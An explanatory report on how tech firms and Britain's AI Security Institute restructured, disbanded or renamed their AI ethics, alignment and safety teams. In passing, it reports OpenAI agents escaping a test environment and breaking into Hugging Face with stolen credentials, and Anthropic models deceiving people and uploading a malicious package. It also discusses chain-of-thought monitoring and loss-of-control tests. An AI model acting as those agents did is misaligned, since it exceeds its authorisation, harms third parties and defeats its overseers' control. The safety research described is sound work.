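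Meta disbanded the team in September 2022, only a year after a vice-president publicly praised it, as Taylor (2022) noted in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*. The company said it was "committed to the team's goals" but gave no reason for the closure, according to Engadget's *Meta dissolves team responsible for discovering 'potential harms to society'*. Meta expected most members to do similar work elsewhere in the company but did not guarantee them jobs, according to a CNET story that APH Networks reposted as *Meta Disbands Team Studying Potential Negative Impacts of Facebook, Instagram*.

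Responsible AI was a separate team that worked on harms from Meta's AI technology. It began in a central AI organisation, but in June 2022 Meta handed ownership of AI systems to its product groups and moved the team to a division called Social Impact. Meta (2022) argued that a central team can achieve only so much if product teams find its work too hard to adopt.

In November 2023 Meta split up its Responsible AI team as well. Most members went to the generative AI product team that Meta had formed that February, Reuters reported, citing The Information. The rest joined the AI infrastructure division, and a spokesperson said the changes would let Meta "better scale to meet our future needs", according to Verdict. Meta also promised, in a statement quoted in International Business Times' *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*, that the former team members would continue to support responsible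 AI work across the company. In less than 18 months these employees had moved from a central organisation to the teams that built the products they were supposed to examine.

### Automated risk review at Meta

Meta also had reviewers who checked before launch whether a new feature could violate privacy, harm minors or spread misleading or toxic content. People did almost all of this work. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (May 2025) revealed internal documents describing a plan to automate up to 90% of the assessments. Fortune (2025) grouped the plan with efforts at Klarna, Salesforce and Duolingo to do more work with AI and fewer people, which suggests that cost was at least part of the reason.

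Under the plan, a product team fills in a questionnaire and an AI system assesses the risk. Meta said that it would automate only "low risks" and that people would still handle complex cases, according to The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection*. That is hard to reconcile with the documents. NPR reported that the system would handle most approvals of critical updates to Meta's algorithms, new safety features and changes to how people can share content. A change to a safety feature could be minor, but it doesn't seem obviously low risk.

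Meta could not simply abolish the reviews, because an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection regulator, has required it to review product updates for privacy since 2012, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*. The agreement gives Meta a reason to keep a privacy review but much less reason to keep people checking for misinformation. Meta says it has spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme. Products in the European Union, where the law demands more, go through a separate process.

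The former executive in TechRepublic's headline thought automation would create more risk. Another person told NPR that a company that wants both speed and quality has to use more AI, "because humans can only do so much", but that people must check the systems. AI models have improved a great deal since then, and a good one may well detect problems that a tired reviewer with a long queue would miss.

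The greater weakness is probably the questionnaire. Suppose a team changes a setting so that teenagers' locations become visible to friends of friends. Asked on the form whether the feature collects new data, the team truthfully answers no, because the app already had the locations. A human reviewer might ask who can now see them. An AI reviewer could check this too, but only if Meta lets it investigate the feature instead of scoring the form. The product team also has a launch date to meet and little reason to volunteer a problem nobody asked about.

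Microsoft also automates part of its process. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, employees answer a short set of factual questions, software directs them to the requirements that apply to their product, and experts still give guidance. At Meta, the software would approve most changes itself, according to NPR. At both companies, turning the work into a form made it easier to automate, which is the danger Abbott saw in routine inference.

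### Embedding and the power to object

Microsoft and Meta both defended breaking up central teams by arguing that people who worry about harm should work beside the people who build products. Microsoft calls its arrangement "hub-and-spoke" and says it copied the model from its privacy, security and accessibility programmes. The hub writes rules and supplies expertise. The spokes are "champions" in engineering and sales teams who spot problems and help colleagues assess them.

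This argument has considerable merit. A designer who joins a project in its first week can suggest a change when it takes an afternoon to make, whereas a central team may hear about the product six weeks before launch. Embedding could also help people like one of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees, whose ethics team had no product and had to look for one. And a central team of 30 cannot follow everything a company the size of Microsoft makes.

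Some staff objected to the closure, and one Ethics and Society employee told Platformer that Microsoft had "exposed the business to risk and human beings to risk". A member of a central team can write a critical memo with colleagues who share the concern, and their manager's bonus may not depend on the launch. An embedded designer with the same concern may be alone and report to a manager who is trying to meet the deadline.

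Ethics and Society apparently had no power to stop anything. Its members protested to a vice-president, who turned them down, and by their account Microsoft did not adopt the main proposals in a memo they wrote. Dispersing the team therefore removed organised criticism but probably not a veto. Embedded staff may now fix more small problems, while fewer people ask whether the company should launch the product at all.

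Three kinds of evidence would help to show which effect is larger.

| Evidence | If embedding spreads responsibility | If embedding removes objectors |
|---|---|---|
| Power to block a launch | Embedded staff can appeal over the product manager's head, and sometimes win | Objections stop with the product manager |
| Reporting lines | Someone outside the product group has a say in their pay and promotion | The product group decides both |
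| Headcount over time | The posts still exist years later, and people do the work full time | Staff drift into ordinary product work or leave |

Microsoft has published some evidence that its reviews can block sales. It credits its sensitive uses review with the decision to turn down a deal with a California police department that wanted real-time facial recognition on body and dashboard cameras. After a similar review, it restricted access to a service that imitates voices, and Microsoft (2022) promised similar controls for facial recognition. These decisions cost the company sales, so the reviews are more than a formality.

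However, these examples concern what customers may do with Microsoft's technology. Ethics and Society faced the harder case of a product the chief executive wanted to launch quickly. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) states that senior experts review generative AI products before launch and can add requirements. When they find gaps, they "agree on further mitigations" with product teams and leaders, which sounds more like negotiation than a veto.

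Microsoft's teams had submitted just over 200 sensitive use cases by January 2021, more than 900 by the end of 2023 and more than 1,900 by June 2026. The number that Microsoft refused or delayed would be more informative, since submissions would rise anyway as the company built more AI. At Meta, the race filter is a good example of a team's influence, but that influence took the form of advice, and the team that gave it no longer exists.

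Microsoft's reporting lines are also partly public. Crampton reports to Smith, which gives the Office of Responsible AI some distance from product managers, and a board committee oversees the programme. Each division has a vice-president accountable for following the rules, according to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). But senior leaders choose the champions from their own organisations, so a champion who objects to a launch may be objecting to the person who appointed them.

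The Responsible AI Council sits above them all. Smith leads it with Scott, one of the two executives whose pressure Montgomery cited in 2022. Scott has the authority to slow a product down, which could make the council more effective, but he has also been responsible for getting products out quickly.

Microsoft's headcount supports its side of the argument. By the end of 2023 it had more than 400 people working on responsible AI, more than 200 of them full time, compared with 129 full time that spring. Full-time staff grew by more than 70 while the total grew by only about 60, so full-time posts must have replaced some part-time ones, unless Microsoft changed how it counted.

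An advocacy group objected that the total was still small. The Center for AI Policy's *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024) assumed 300 full-time-equivalent posts and compared them with an outside estimate of 7,133 AI employees, a share of about 4%. Both numbers are rough. The dispute is about how many of those people could criticise a product without displeasing their own manager, which the share doesn't measure. Microsoft listed headcount among the key takeaways of its 2024 report, but the key takeaways in 2026 gave numbers of reviews instead.

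Microsoft's case for embedding is fairly convincing for everyday work, because it kept a central office with rules that product teams have to follow. Meta's case is weaker because it also dispersed the central team, then planned to hand most reviews to software that relies on what product teams report. A study that recorded what the transferred employees worked on over a few years, and whether anyone took their advice, would be better evidence than any of these figures.

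### Reviews for regulators and customers

Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft carried out nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features, and more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses. Much of this work has a legal purpose. When the EU's AI Act banned practices such as social scoring, Microsoft sent its engineering teams a questionnaire to find any product that might be affected, and added the same questions to its permanent review system. It also rewrote its contracts to prohibit customers from using its services for social scoring. For the latest version of the Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws.

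Customers are the other main reason Microsoft does this work. Nearly 30% of the recent sensitive use cases were systems Microsoft was building for particular customers, many of them in healthcare and finance. A hospital is accountable to regulators and patients, so it wants documents that explain what a system can do and where it fails. Responsible AI staff who help win a hospital's contract can cite it when budgets are set. Meta mostly sells advertising, and its users rarely ask for such documents, which may be one reason it was more willing to do without human reviewers.

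Microsoft still does some responsible AI work that no law obviously requires. In 2025 its Office of Responsible AI started an Emerging Technologies programme to study new capabilities, such as chatbots that remember their users, before the company has a formal policy on them. This resembles the work of Ethics and Society, which made rules where none existed. A new policy on "sensitive interactions" is also meant to keep users from becoming emotionally entangled with chatbots.

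Reviews can affect designs too. Before launching Copilot Health, a service that answers medical questions, the product team worked with the office and identified the risk that users would leave out important facts. Someone with a sore calf, for example, might not mention a recent long flight. The team designed the service to ask follow-up questions. Microsoft chose this example, so it may not be typical.

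The newer reviews may leave out harm to artists, the subject of the 2022 memo. Bing Image Creator now offers an image model that Microsoft built itself. The company's account of testing that model and its predecessor lists the main risks as explicit violence, nudity and child safety, and does not include harm to artists. For the earlier model, the team made the filters for images of children stricter even though this blocked some harmless pictures. Microsoft announced a Customer Copyright Commitment in 2023, but presents it as one of its promises to customers, and most of the artists whose styles the tool could copy are not Microsoft's customers.

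## OpenAI and Anthropic: what alignment teams have gained and lost

Alignment researchers help train the most capable models, their chief executives repeat their warnings in public, and people who follow the AI industry often describe alignment as the winner among the three occupations. But since 2023 OpenAI has broken up three teams that worked on the long-term dangers and purpose of AI, and it disputes a report that it broke up a fourth. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, recently postponed training a model partly to improve its alignment, but it has also lost safety researchers who thought the whole industry was moving too fast.

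| OpenAI team | Dates | Remit | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people | Its leaders resigned and OpenAI moved the others into research teams |
| AGI Readiness | Until October 2024 | Advise on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AI as capable as people | Its leader resigned and OpenAI divided its staff and projects |
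| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to February 2026 | Keep the company true to its mission of benefiting humanity | OpenAI reassigned its members |
| Preparedness | From October 2023 | Assess catastrophic risks from models and design ways to contain them | Disputed since August 2026 |

### Superalignment and the promise of computing power

OpenAI put its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike in charge of its Superalignment team. It gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligent AI, and promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Google, Microsoft and Meta made no comparable offer to their ethics teams.

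OpenAI's promise to give its alignment team 20% of its computing power was less generous than it sounded, because the promise covered only what the company already had, and OpenAI kept buying more. If the total had tripled every year, for example, the promised amount would have been under 7% of the total after one year and about 2% after two. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never come close to getting the 20%, and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for chips.

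The team's best-known experiment helps explain why it had trouble competing for those chips. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues (2023) studied whether people could supervise a system more capable than themselves. No such system existed, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained a model about as capable as GPT-2 on a task, had it label new examples, and then trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels, including the mistaken ones. GPT-4 outperformed the small model, and on language tasks the best method brought it close to the level of GPT-3.5. If something similar works between people and superintelligence, it could be extremely important. But selling ChatGPT in 2023 didn't require it, because people could still judge most of ChatGPT's answers themselves.

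Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, took over the alignment work but left in August for Anthropic, which had already hired Leike.

### Two advisory teams

AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment mostly gave advice, like the "ethics owners" whom Metcalf and colleagues interviewed in 2019. Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness, studied how prepared OpenAI and everyone else were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. When he resigned in October 2024, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready. He also said that OpenAI's limits on publishing had become too restrictive for him, a milder version of the problem Gebru had at Google.

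The team's economists went to OpenAI's new chief economist, and some of its other projects went to Mission Alignment, a team then about a month old. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked Joshua Achiam to lead Mission Alignment and work on the company's culture and plans. In February 2026 Platformer reported that OpenAI had moved Mission Alignment's six or seven members elsewhere and made Achiam its "chief futurist". After 16 months, the projects Brundage had handed over needed a new team again. OpenAI called the change a routine reorganisation.

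Despite its name, Mission Alignment worked mainly on aligning the company rather than its models, so its closure is weak evidence about the position of people who train models. Both closures are better evidence that teams of advisers are as easy to break up at an AI laboratory as at Microsoft, even when they advise on catastrophic risks.

### Research and safety under one executive

OpenAI kept its technical safety teams but changed who was in charge of them. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), which relays a report in Wired, says that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in July 2026 that the teams would report to Mia Glaese in the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems for two years, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. Stan counts this as the second time in under two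 years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

Someone who controls both research and safety can decide to delay a training run, while a separate head of safety has to persuade a colleague. Glaese also knows the work, having been first author on a 2022 DeepMind paper about training a chatbot called Sparrow to follow rules. In one sense, an alignment researcher gained authority over part of OpenAI's research.

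But the same executive, Glaese, is now responsible for both research progress and the checks on it. If a test in the last week of a project suggests that a model hides its mistakes, Glaese has to weigh the finding against the research schedule. At Microsoft, by contrast, the head of the Office of Responsible AI reports to the company's president. OpenAI's arrangement could lead to faster corrections or fewer objections, and the outcome probably depends a lot on Glaese.

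### What is disputed about Preparedness

OpenAI's Preparedness team tested models for the dangerous capabilities named in the company's frontier safety framework. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shut the team at the end of July and given its work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, whom it now called its head of safety. Constantin (2026) gives both accounts in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* and notes that the newspaper had not withdrawn its report.

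The two sides agree that OpenAI has divided the work by subject and that senior people are responsible for each part. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The two sides disagree about whether the people doing the work still form a team. The dispute is partly about the word "team", but some facts would help settle it, such as whether the group has its own budget and whether anyone below Jain is responsible for judging a model's risks as a whole.

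An incident that OpenAI revealed that July shows why someone should look at the whole. A swarm of its AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to get information they needed for a task. A cybersecurity specialist would ask how the agents were able to break in, while an alignment researcher would ask why they did. Someone working only on the first question could record an impressive hacking ability and miss that nobody had told the agents to use it on a real company. Jain or another team at OpenAI may well connect the two questions, but the subject leaders would not automatically do so.

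Constantin writes that "the timing is the story", because the change came only weeks after the attack. The timing does make it hard to believe that OpenAI reorganised because it thought catastrophic risks had become less serious, but it is less helpful for choosing between the other explanations. OpenAI may have wanted specialists closer to the models after a bad failure, or a simpler company before selling shares to the public. The company reportedly described the change as streamlining ahead of that sale.

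### A resignation and three dismissals

On 3 October 2026 David Robinson announced in an essay for The Atlantic that he had resigned from OpenAI, where he had worked for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches. He argued, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), that OpenAI looks for problems by trial and error and improves its safeguards afterwards. He said this method "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), Robinson wanted AI companies to be as careful as nuclear power plants and thought that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care.

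OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. This is probably true, but it doesn't address Robinson's objection. He accepted that the company improves its safeguards in response to problems, but objected to waiting for the problems to happen. A safety report written for each launch can also become part of the routine he criticised, since its author describes the tests and the remaining risks while other people set the launch date.

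OpenAI had also just fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also gives the researchers' side. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the independent nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

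OpenAI did not say which information the researchers had mishandled, so outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were fair. An employee with good motives can still break a reasonable confidentiality rule. But Google also cited confidential files when it dismissed Margaret Mitchell in 2021, and in both cases the company alone decided what its safety or ethics experts could take outside the company. The researchers said the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly. If so, even if the dismissals were fair, OpenAI will find it harder to learn of problems from the people best placed to notice them.

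### Anthropic's delay

The best evidence that alignment can affect a company's schedule comes from Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of text and other data. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he calls six weeks a very substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

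Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) to projects that included alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports another new rule, which makes the company wait 14 days before it uses a new model to help improve later ones. That gives researchers a chance to discover that a model cheats or sabotages work before it helps build its successor. Amodei's essay also announced a pause in the general release of new frontier models until filters against misuse improve, a measure closer to the work of Anthropic's Safeguards team, formerly called trust and safety.

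Anthropic cited the state of its alignment work as a reason to postpone its most important project. None of the interview studies of responsible AI staff describes anything on this scale.

The delay is weaker evidence of the alignment staff's power. Amodei announced it as a company decision, and nothing he has published suggests that the alignment team could have imposed it on him. Security was the other main reason for the delay, so computer security staff deserve part of the credit. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that employees would probably expose a pause that was only for show. That seems reasonable, given how often Anthropic's staff speak publicly, but it doesn't confirm that the pause was real.

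The delay may also do little to slow the industry as a whole, because it binds only Anthropic. Gangwar reports that the company wants other AI developers to do the same, but it cannot force them to. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants a far longer slowdown and proposed in July 2026 that the world delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The main benefit of the six-week delay is likely to be better security and a better-aligned model in January.

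The cause of the decision is also unclear. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it, and he had called for slower AI development in an essay that September (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). His public argument came before the change in staffing, as one would expect if persuasion had worked. But by then the Hugging Face attack had happened, and Anthropic's own models had deceived people on the internet and uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. These incidents gave Amodei good reasons to delay even if no alignment researcher had persuaded him.

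### Leaving the companies

Many of the researchers who have said the most about these companies have left them. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic quit in the same week in February. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR at the end of August, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) agrees with Coxon that AI companies are about to impose an unprecedented level of risk on society. Benton also writes that many former colleagues are terrified, and that Evan Hubinger, Benton's former manager, is sincere when he puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%.

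Hubinger gave that estimate in public while helping to lead Anthropic's alignment research. A product reviewer at Meta who said something similar about Instagram would probably lose their job. Alignment researchers have unusual freedom to call their employer's technology dangerous, partly because the chief executives do so too. But this freedom doesn't give them the power to stop anything. Coxon told Time that colleagues had fallen into "almost resignation" and believed the best they could do was make their own part of the work as safe as possible.

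In October, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, went further and asked safety-minded staff to leave. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) argues that safety work at these companies is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He admits that insiders have far more information and resources than outsiders. He also has an interest in the outcome, because he founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he tells readers that it lacks "people like you". The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work, so it can pay some of the people who leave.

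The usual argument for staying is that someone less careful would take over. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gives the example of someone who thinks fast AI development has about an 80% chance of going well if their company leads it and only 60% if another company does. Stopping alone then makes a good outcome less likely, even though a 20% chance of disaster is appalling. The calculation is valid, but staff at every company can make it with their own employer as the careful one. Bengio makes the same objection to the companies, each of which believes that only it would use the technology responsibly.

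A single resignation probably changes little, since the company can hire a replacement. Many resignations could delay a project, but would also leave fewer people on staff who are inclined to object. Benton's choice avoids part of this problem, because METR inspects AI companies from outside and can still use what its staff learned inside them. However, METR could investigate the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI gave it access.

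### What alignment staff have that ethics staff lacked

Alignment researchers have skills that also make products better, and reinforcement learning from human feedback is the clearest example. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) applied it to GPT-3, which often continued a user's text when the user wanted an answer. People preferred the outputs of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The researchers, including Leike, presented the method as alignment work, and it became the basis of ChatGPT.

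An alignment team can show managers a graph in which users like the new model more, while responsible AI staff have little evidence of the complaints they prevent. The graph helps the alignment team when budgets are set, and because users like the changes, product managers often want the same ones as safety researchers.

Alignment teams also have access to training. Heidecke's work at OpenAI included rule-based rewards, a method that scores a model's answers on how well they follow written rules and trains the model to favour answers that score well. Someone doing this work helps make the model and can change how it behaves in millions of conversations. The responsible AI staff in the interview studies usually had to ask an engineer on another team to make the change.

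Alignment researchers also have some bargaining power because they are scarce. Few people have both trained a frontier model and studied how it might deceive its developers, and a rival may hire those who leave. Leike had a job at a direct competitor within two weeks of resigning. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness at $555,000 a year plus shares. Content moderators never had this bargaining power, and trust and safety managers lost much of theirs when technology companies stopped hiring.

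### Why companies still break up the teams

These advantages belong to researchers more than to their teams. OpenAI could dissolve Superalignment and still keep most of its researchers, because they knew how to train models and were useful in other groups. This also made the team easier to dissolve. Microsoft, by contrast, laid off the last seven members of its Ethics and Society team. When their team closes, alignment researchers are more likely to keep their jobs but lose the right to choose what they work on.

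Superalignment's experiments needed the same chips as OpenAI's next product, and a company with a fixed supply of chips has to decide every week who gets them. The gain from a product experiment may be visible within a month, while the gain from research on superintelligence depends on a system that doesn't exist yet. The promise of 20% of compute should have protected the team from that weekly comparison, but nobody outside the company could enforce it.

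Several of OpenAI's teams also depended heavily on their leaders. Superalignment lasted less than a year and ended when Sutskever and Leike left, and AGI Readiness ended when Brundage left. A hospital keeps its radiology department when the head resigns because doctors, patients and regulators expect it to have one. OpenAI's staff don't seem to have similar expectations about which safety teams the company will have in a year.

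Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 people also shows how easily staff can move into and out of alignment work. The transfer is good for alignment research if the newcomers learn the work quickly. But they came from the teams that make models more capable, and they needed no exam or licence to switch. Amodei could move them back just as easily once training starts in January. Such moves are easy because alignment work and ordinary AI engineering require many of the same skills, which is also why companies value alignment work.

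### Safety work and product work

The same overlap makes it hard to tell how much safety work a company does. Suppose researchers train a chatbot to stop inventing sources. Lawyers who pay for it are pleased, and the company sells more subscriptions. The change also makes the model more honest, which alignment researchers want for reasons unrelated to sales. Work on how ChatGPT answers users in distress likewise protects both the users and the company's reputation. A manager can fairly count all of this as safety work, though a critic could fairly reply that the company would have paid for it anyway.

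Bengio's complaint about making models easier to ship is strongest here. A more obedient model is easier to sell, so the company may release it sooner and spend the income on a more capable one. But a company that sold disobedient models would not obviously be safer, and hundreds of millions of people use these products now. It would be perverse to prefer alignment methods that customers dislike.

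A better way to judge an alignment team's standing is to look at work that requires the company to give something up and that customers won't notice. Examples include Superalignment's research, Anthropic's 14-day wait and the monitoring of models' reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another model can read it to catch a plan to cheat. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers could easily lose this ability, for instance by training models in ways that make the reasoning less readable. A company that wants to keep it may have to turn down a training method that would make its next model cheaper or more capable. If competitors use the method, the company falls behind, so a commitment makes much more sense if several companies keep it together. OpenAI fired Balesni while he was working on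 commitments of that kind.

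## Renaming the work: fairness, responsibility, safety, security

Companies and governments often rename the teams that deal with AI harms, and outsiders usually can't tell whether the work changed with the name. Britain's AI Safety Institute is an exception because the government published a detailed account of its tasks when it opened in November 2023, and the institute published another after ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

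The institute is a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests advanced models, often before their release, but it can't order a company to hold one back. It had already gone by two other names, the Foundation Model Taskforce and the Frontier AI Taskforce. According to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*, its purpose was the same under all of them.

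### The work under the first name

The institute's original remit was to explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The government's policy paper that month, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), divided the planned tests into four areas. One was whether models could help people commit cybercrime or acquire weapons. Another, "societal impacts", included psychological harm, privacy, manipulation, biased outputs and systemic discrimination. The other two were the strength of a system's safeguards and the risk of losing control of it, for example because it could deceive its operators or copy itself.

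The AI Safety Institute did carry out some of the work on bias. Its researchers invented profiles of teenagers and asked a language model, acting as each teenager's friend, to recommend a career (AI Safety Institute, 2024). They wanted to know whether the advice changed with the teenager's sex or the parents' jobs. For a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. For the same teenager with less affluent parents, the figures were 13% and 74%. The researchers chose career advice because bias there could plausibly affect how much someone earns.

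When researchers repeated an earlier study of image generators, newer models made better pictures but still relied on stereotypes. In some cases, a request for "a poor white person" produced mostly non-white faces.

A responsible AI team at a technology company could have run either study. But such research was a small part of the institute's work, and the institute was already planning to focus its next studies of societal impact on psychological and "epistemic" effects, meaning effects on what people believe and how they come to believe it.

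### The changes of February 2025

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, stated that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and quoted Kyle as saying the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, in a statement on the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) page, Kyle said the name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". That claim is hard to reconcile with the career-advice experiment, which the institute had published only a year earlier.

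The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* allows a closer comparison.

| Subject | Plans and studies, 2023 to 2024 | Research agenda after the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Planned tests, and published studies of career advice and images | No research area |
| Cyberattacks and dangerous science | Planned tests | Still a priority |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse images | No separate work, though cybercrime was on the list | New criminal misuse team, with abuse images as an emerging area |
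| Persuasion and emotional effects | Part of societal impacts | A research area of its own, "human influence" |
| Dependence on AI, jobs and infrastructure | Studies of what people use AI for | New area for 2025, "societal resilience" |
| Loss of control | Planned tests of deception and self-copying | Similar tests, plus research on control and alignment |

Kyle was therefore roughly right about most of the institute's work and wrong about bias.

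The institute still plans to study career advice, but now as part of research on whether people who ask AI about their health, relationships or careers end up better or worse off. In 2024 its researchers asked whether a poor teenager got different advice from a rich one. Under the new agenda, they would ask whether the advice harmed the teenager's wellbeing. In Abbott's terms, this is a new diagnosis of the same conversation. The researchers might still find unfairness, since one planned study is meant to identify groups that AI can deceive more easily, but finding it is no longer a goal in its own right.

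The AI Security Institute's criminal misuse team works with the Home Office, the department responsible for policing. The team collected requests for help with crimes, such as how to embezzle from an employer without getting caught, and reworded them into a large set. A language model then graded other models' answers as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. The institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* also mentions impersonation scams. Trust and safety teams have dealt with these subjects for decades, so the renaming moved the institute closer to their work and further from responsible AI.

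Alignment research also did well. The agenda includes work on keeping AI systems honest as they become far more capable than humans, which few people would call security. The institute still describes itself as the world's largest government team for AI "safety and security" research.

Kyle said the department was dealing with bias elsewhere. It had a Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of solutions to discrimination, and a programme on AI assurance, which means checking that AI systems work as they should. This is a reasonable answer, but it leaves out the institute's main advantage, that companies let it test models before release. Kyle did not say the other programmes would get the same access. A university can repeat the career-advice experiment, but usually only once the public is using the model.

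Some experts feared that the government was "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. One of them was Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. The founding paper had said that the tests of societal impact would build on work by the institute and others, so the institute was losing some influence, though that doesn't make the objection wrong.

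### Why ministers might want a new name

A job may be renamed because the work has changed, or to protect politicians from criticism, raise the work's status or attract different recruits. There is some evidence for each of these reasons in the British case.

The criminal misuse team was new and the work on bias had ended, so "security" was a somewhat more accurate name than before. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, said that it had focused on security from the start, which would mean the old name had been misleading. But the founding paper included both safety and security in the institute's scope, so a government that only wanted accuracy could have used both words.

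The best evidence that the new name was political cover is the reference to freedom of speech. The tests in the institute's founding paper didn't include it, and the closest items were disinformation campaigns and effects on democracy. Ministers were therefore ruling out work that the institute had apparently never been given. That would make sense if they worried that people who saw content moderation as censorship would be suspicious of anything called "safety". In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the change matched "public expectations" of such an organisation, but gave no evidence of what the public expected.

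Security also has powerful departments behind it. Kyle's announcement named the Home Office, the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre as partners, and their support probably makes the institute harder to close. The institute had two dozen researchers in February 2024 and more recently, as the AI Security Institute, reported over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The new name explains little of this growth, because AI became far more important to governments over the same period.

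The evidence on recruitment is mixed. The word "security" in a title may appeal to people from the intelligence services, and one interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. But the institute's leaders have also included researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Chris Summerfield, the Oxford neuroscientist who led the early work on societal impacts, later became research director, so the institute had not sidelined people who study AI's social effects.

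### "Safetywashing" and the argument for a narrower goal

Critics call it "safetywashing" when someone presents work as AI safety although it does little to make AI less dangerous. A company might publish rising scores on a "safety" test that any more capable model would pass. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* reports this charge against researchers who treat benchmarks and red teaming as substitutes for moral criteria. Renaming a team invites the same suspicion, because a company can put "safety" in a job title without giving anyone more staff or authority.

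The British renaming was close to the opposite of safetywashing. The institute kept researching alignment and loss of control under a name that suggests hackers and terrorists, so if the name misleads anyone, it leads them to underestimate how much safety research the institute does.

Someone who prefers the narrower word "security" can reply that safety has no agreed limits, so nobody can tell whether an institute has achieved it. Security questions, such as whether a model can break into a simulated network, are often easier to answer. The institute has built more than 80 automated tests of cyber skills and 50 tasks that measure whether a model could copy itself across the internet. *Mind the Gap* describes a related complaint about AI ethics, that a call for "justice" or "inclusivity" may not give an engineer anything specific to change.

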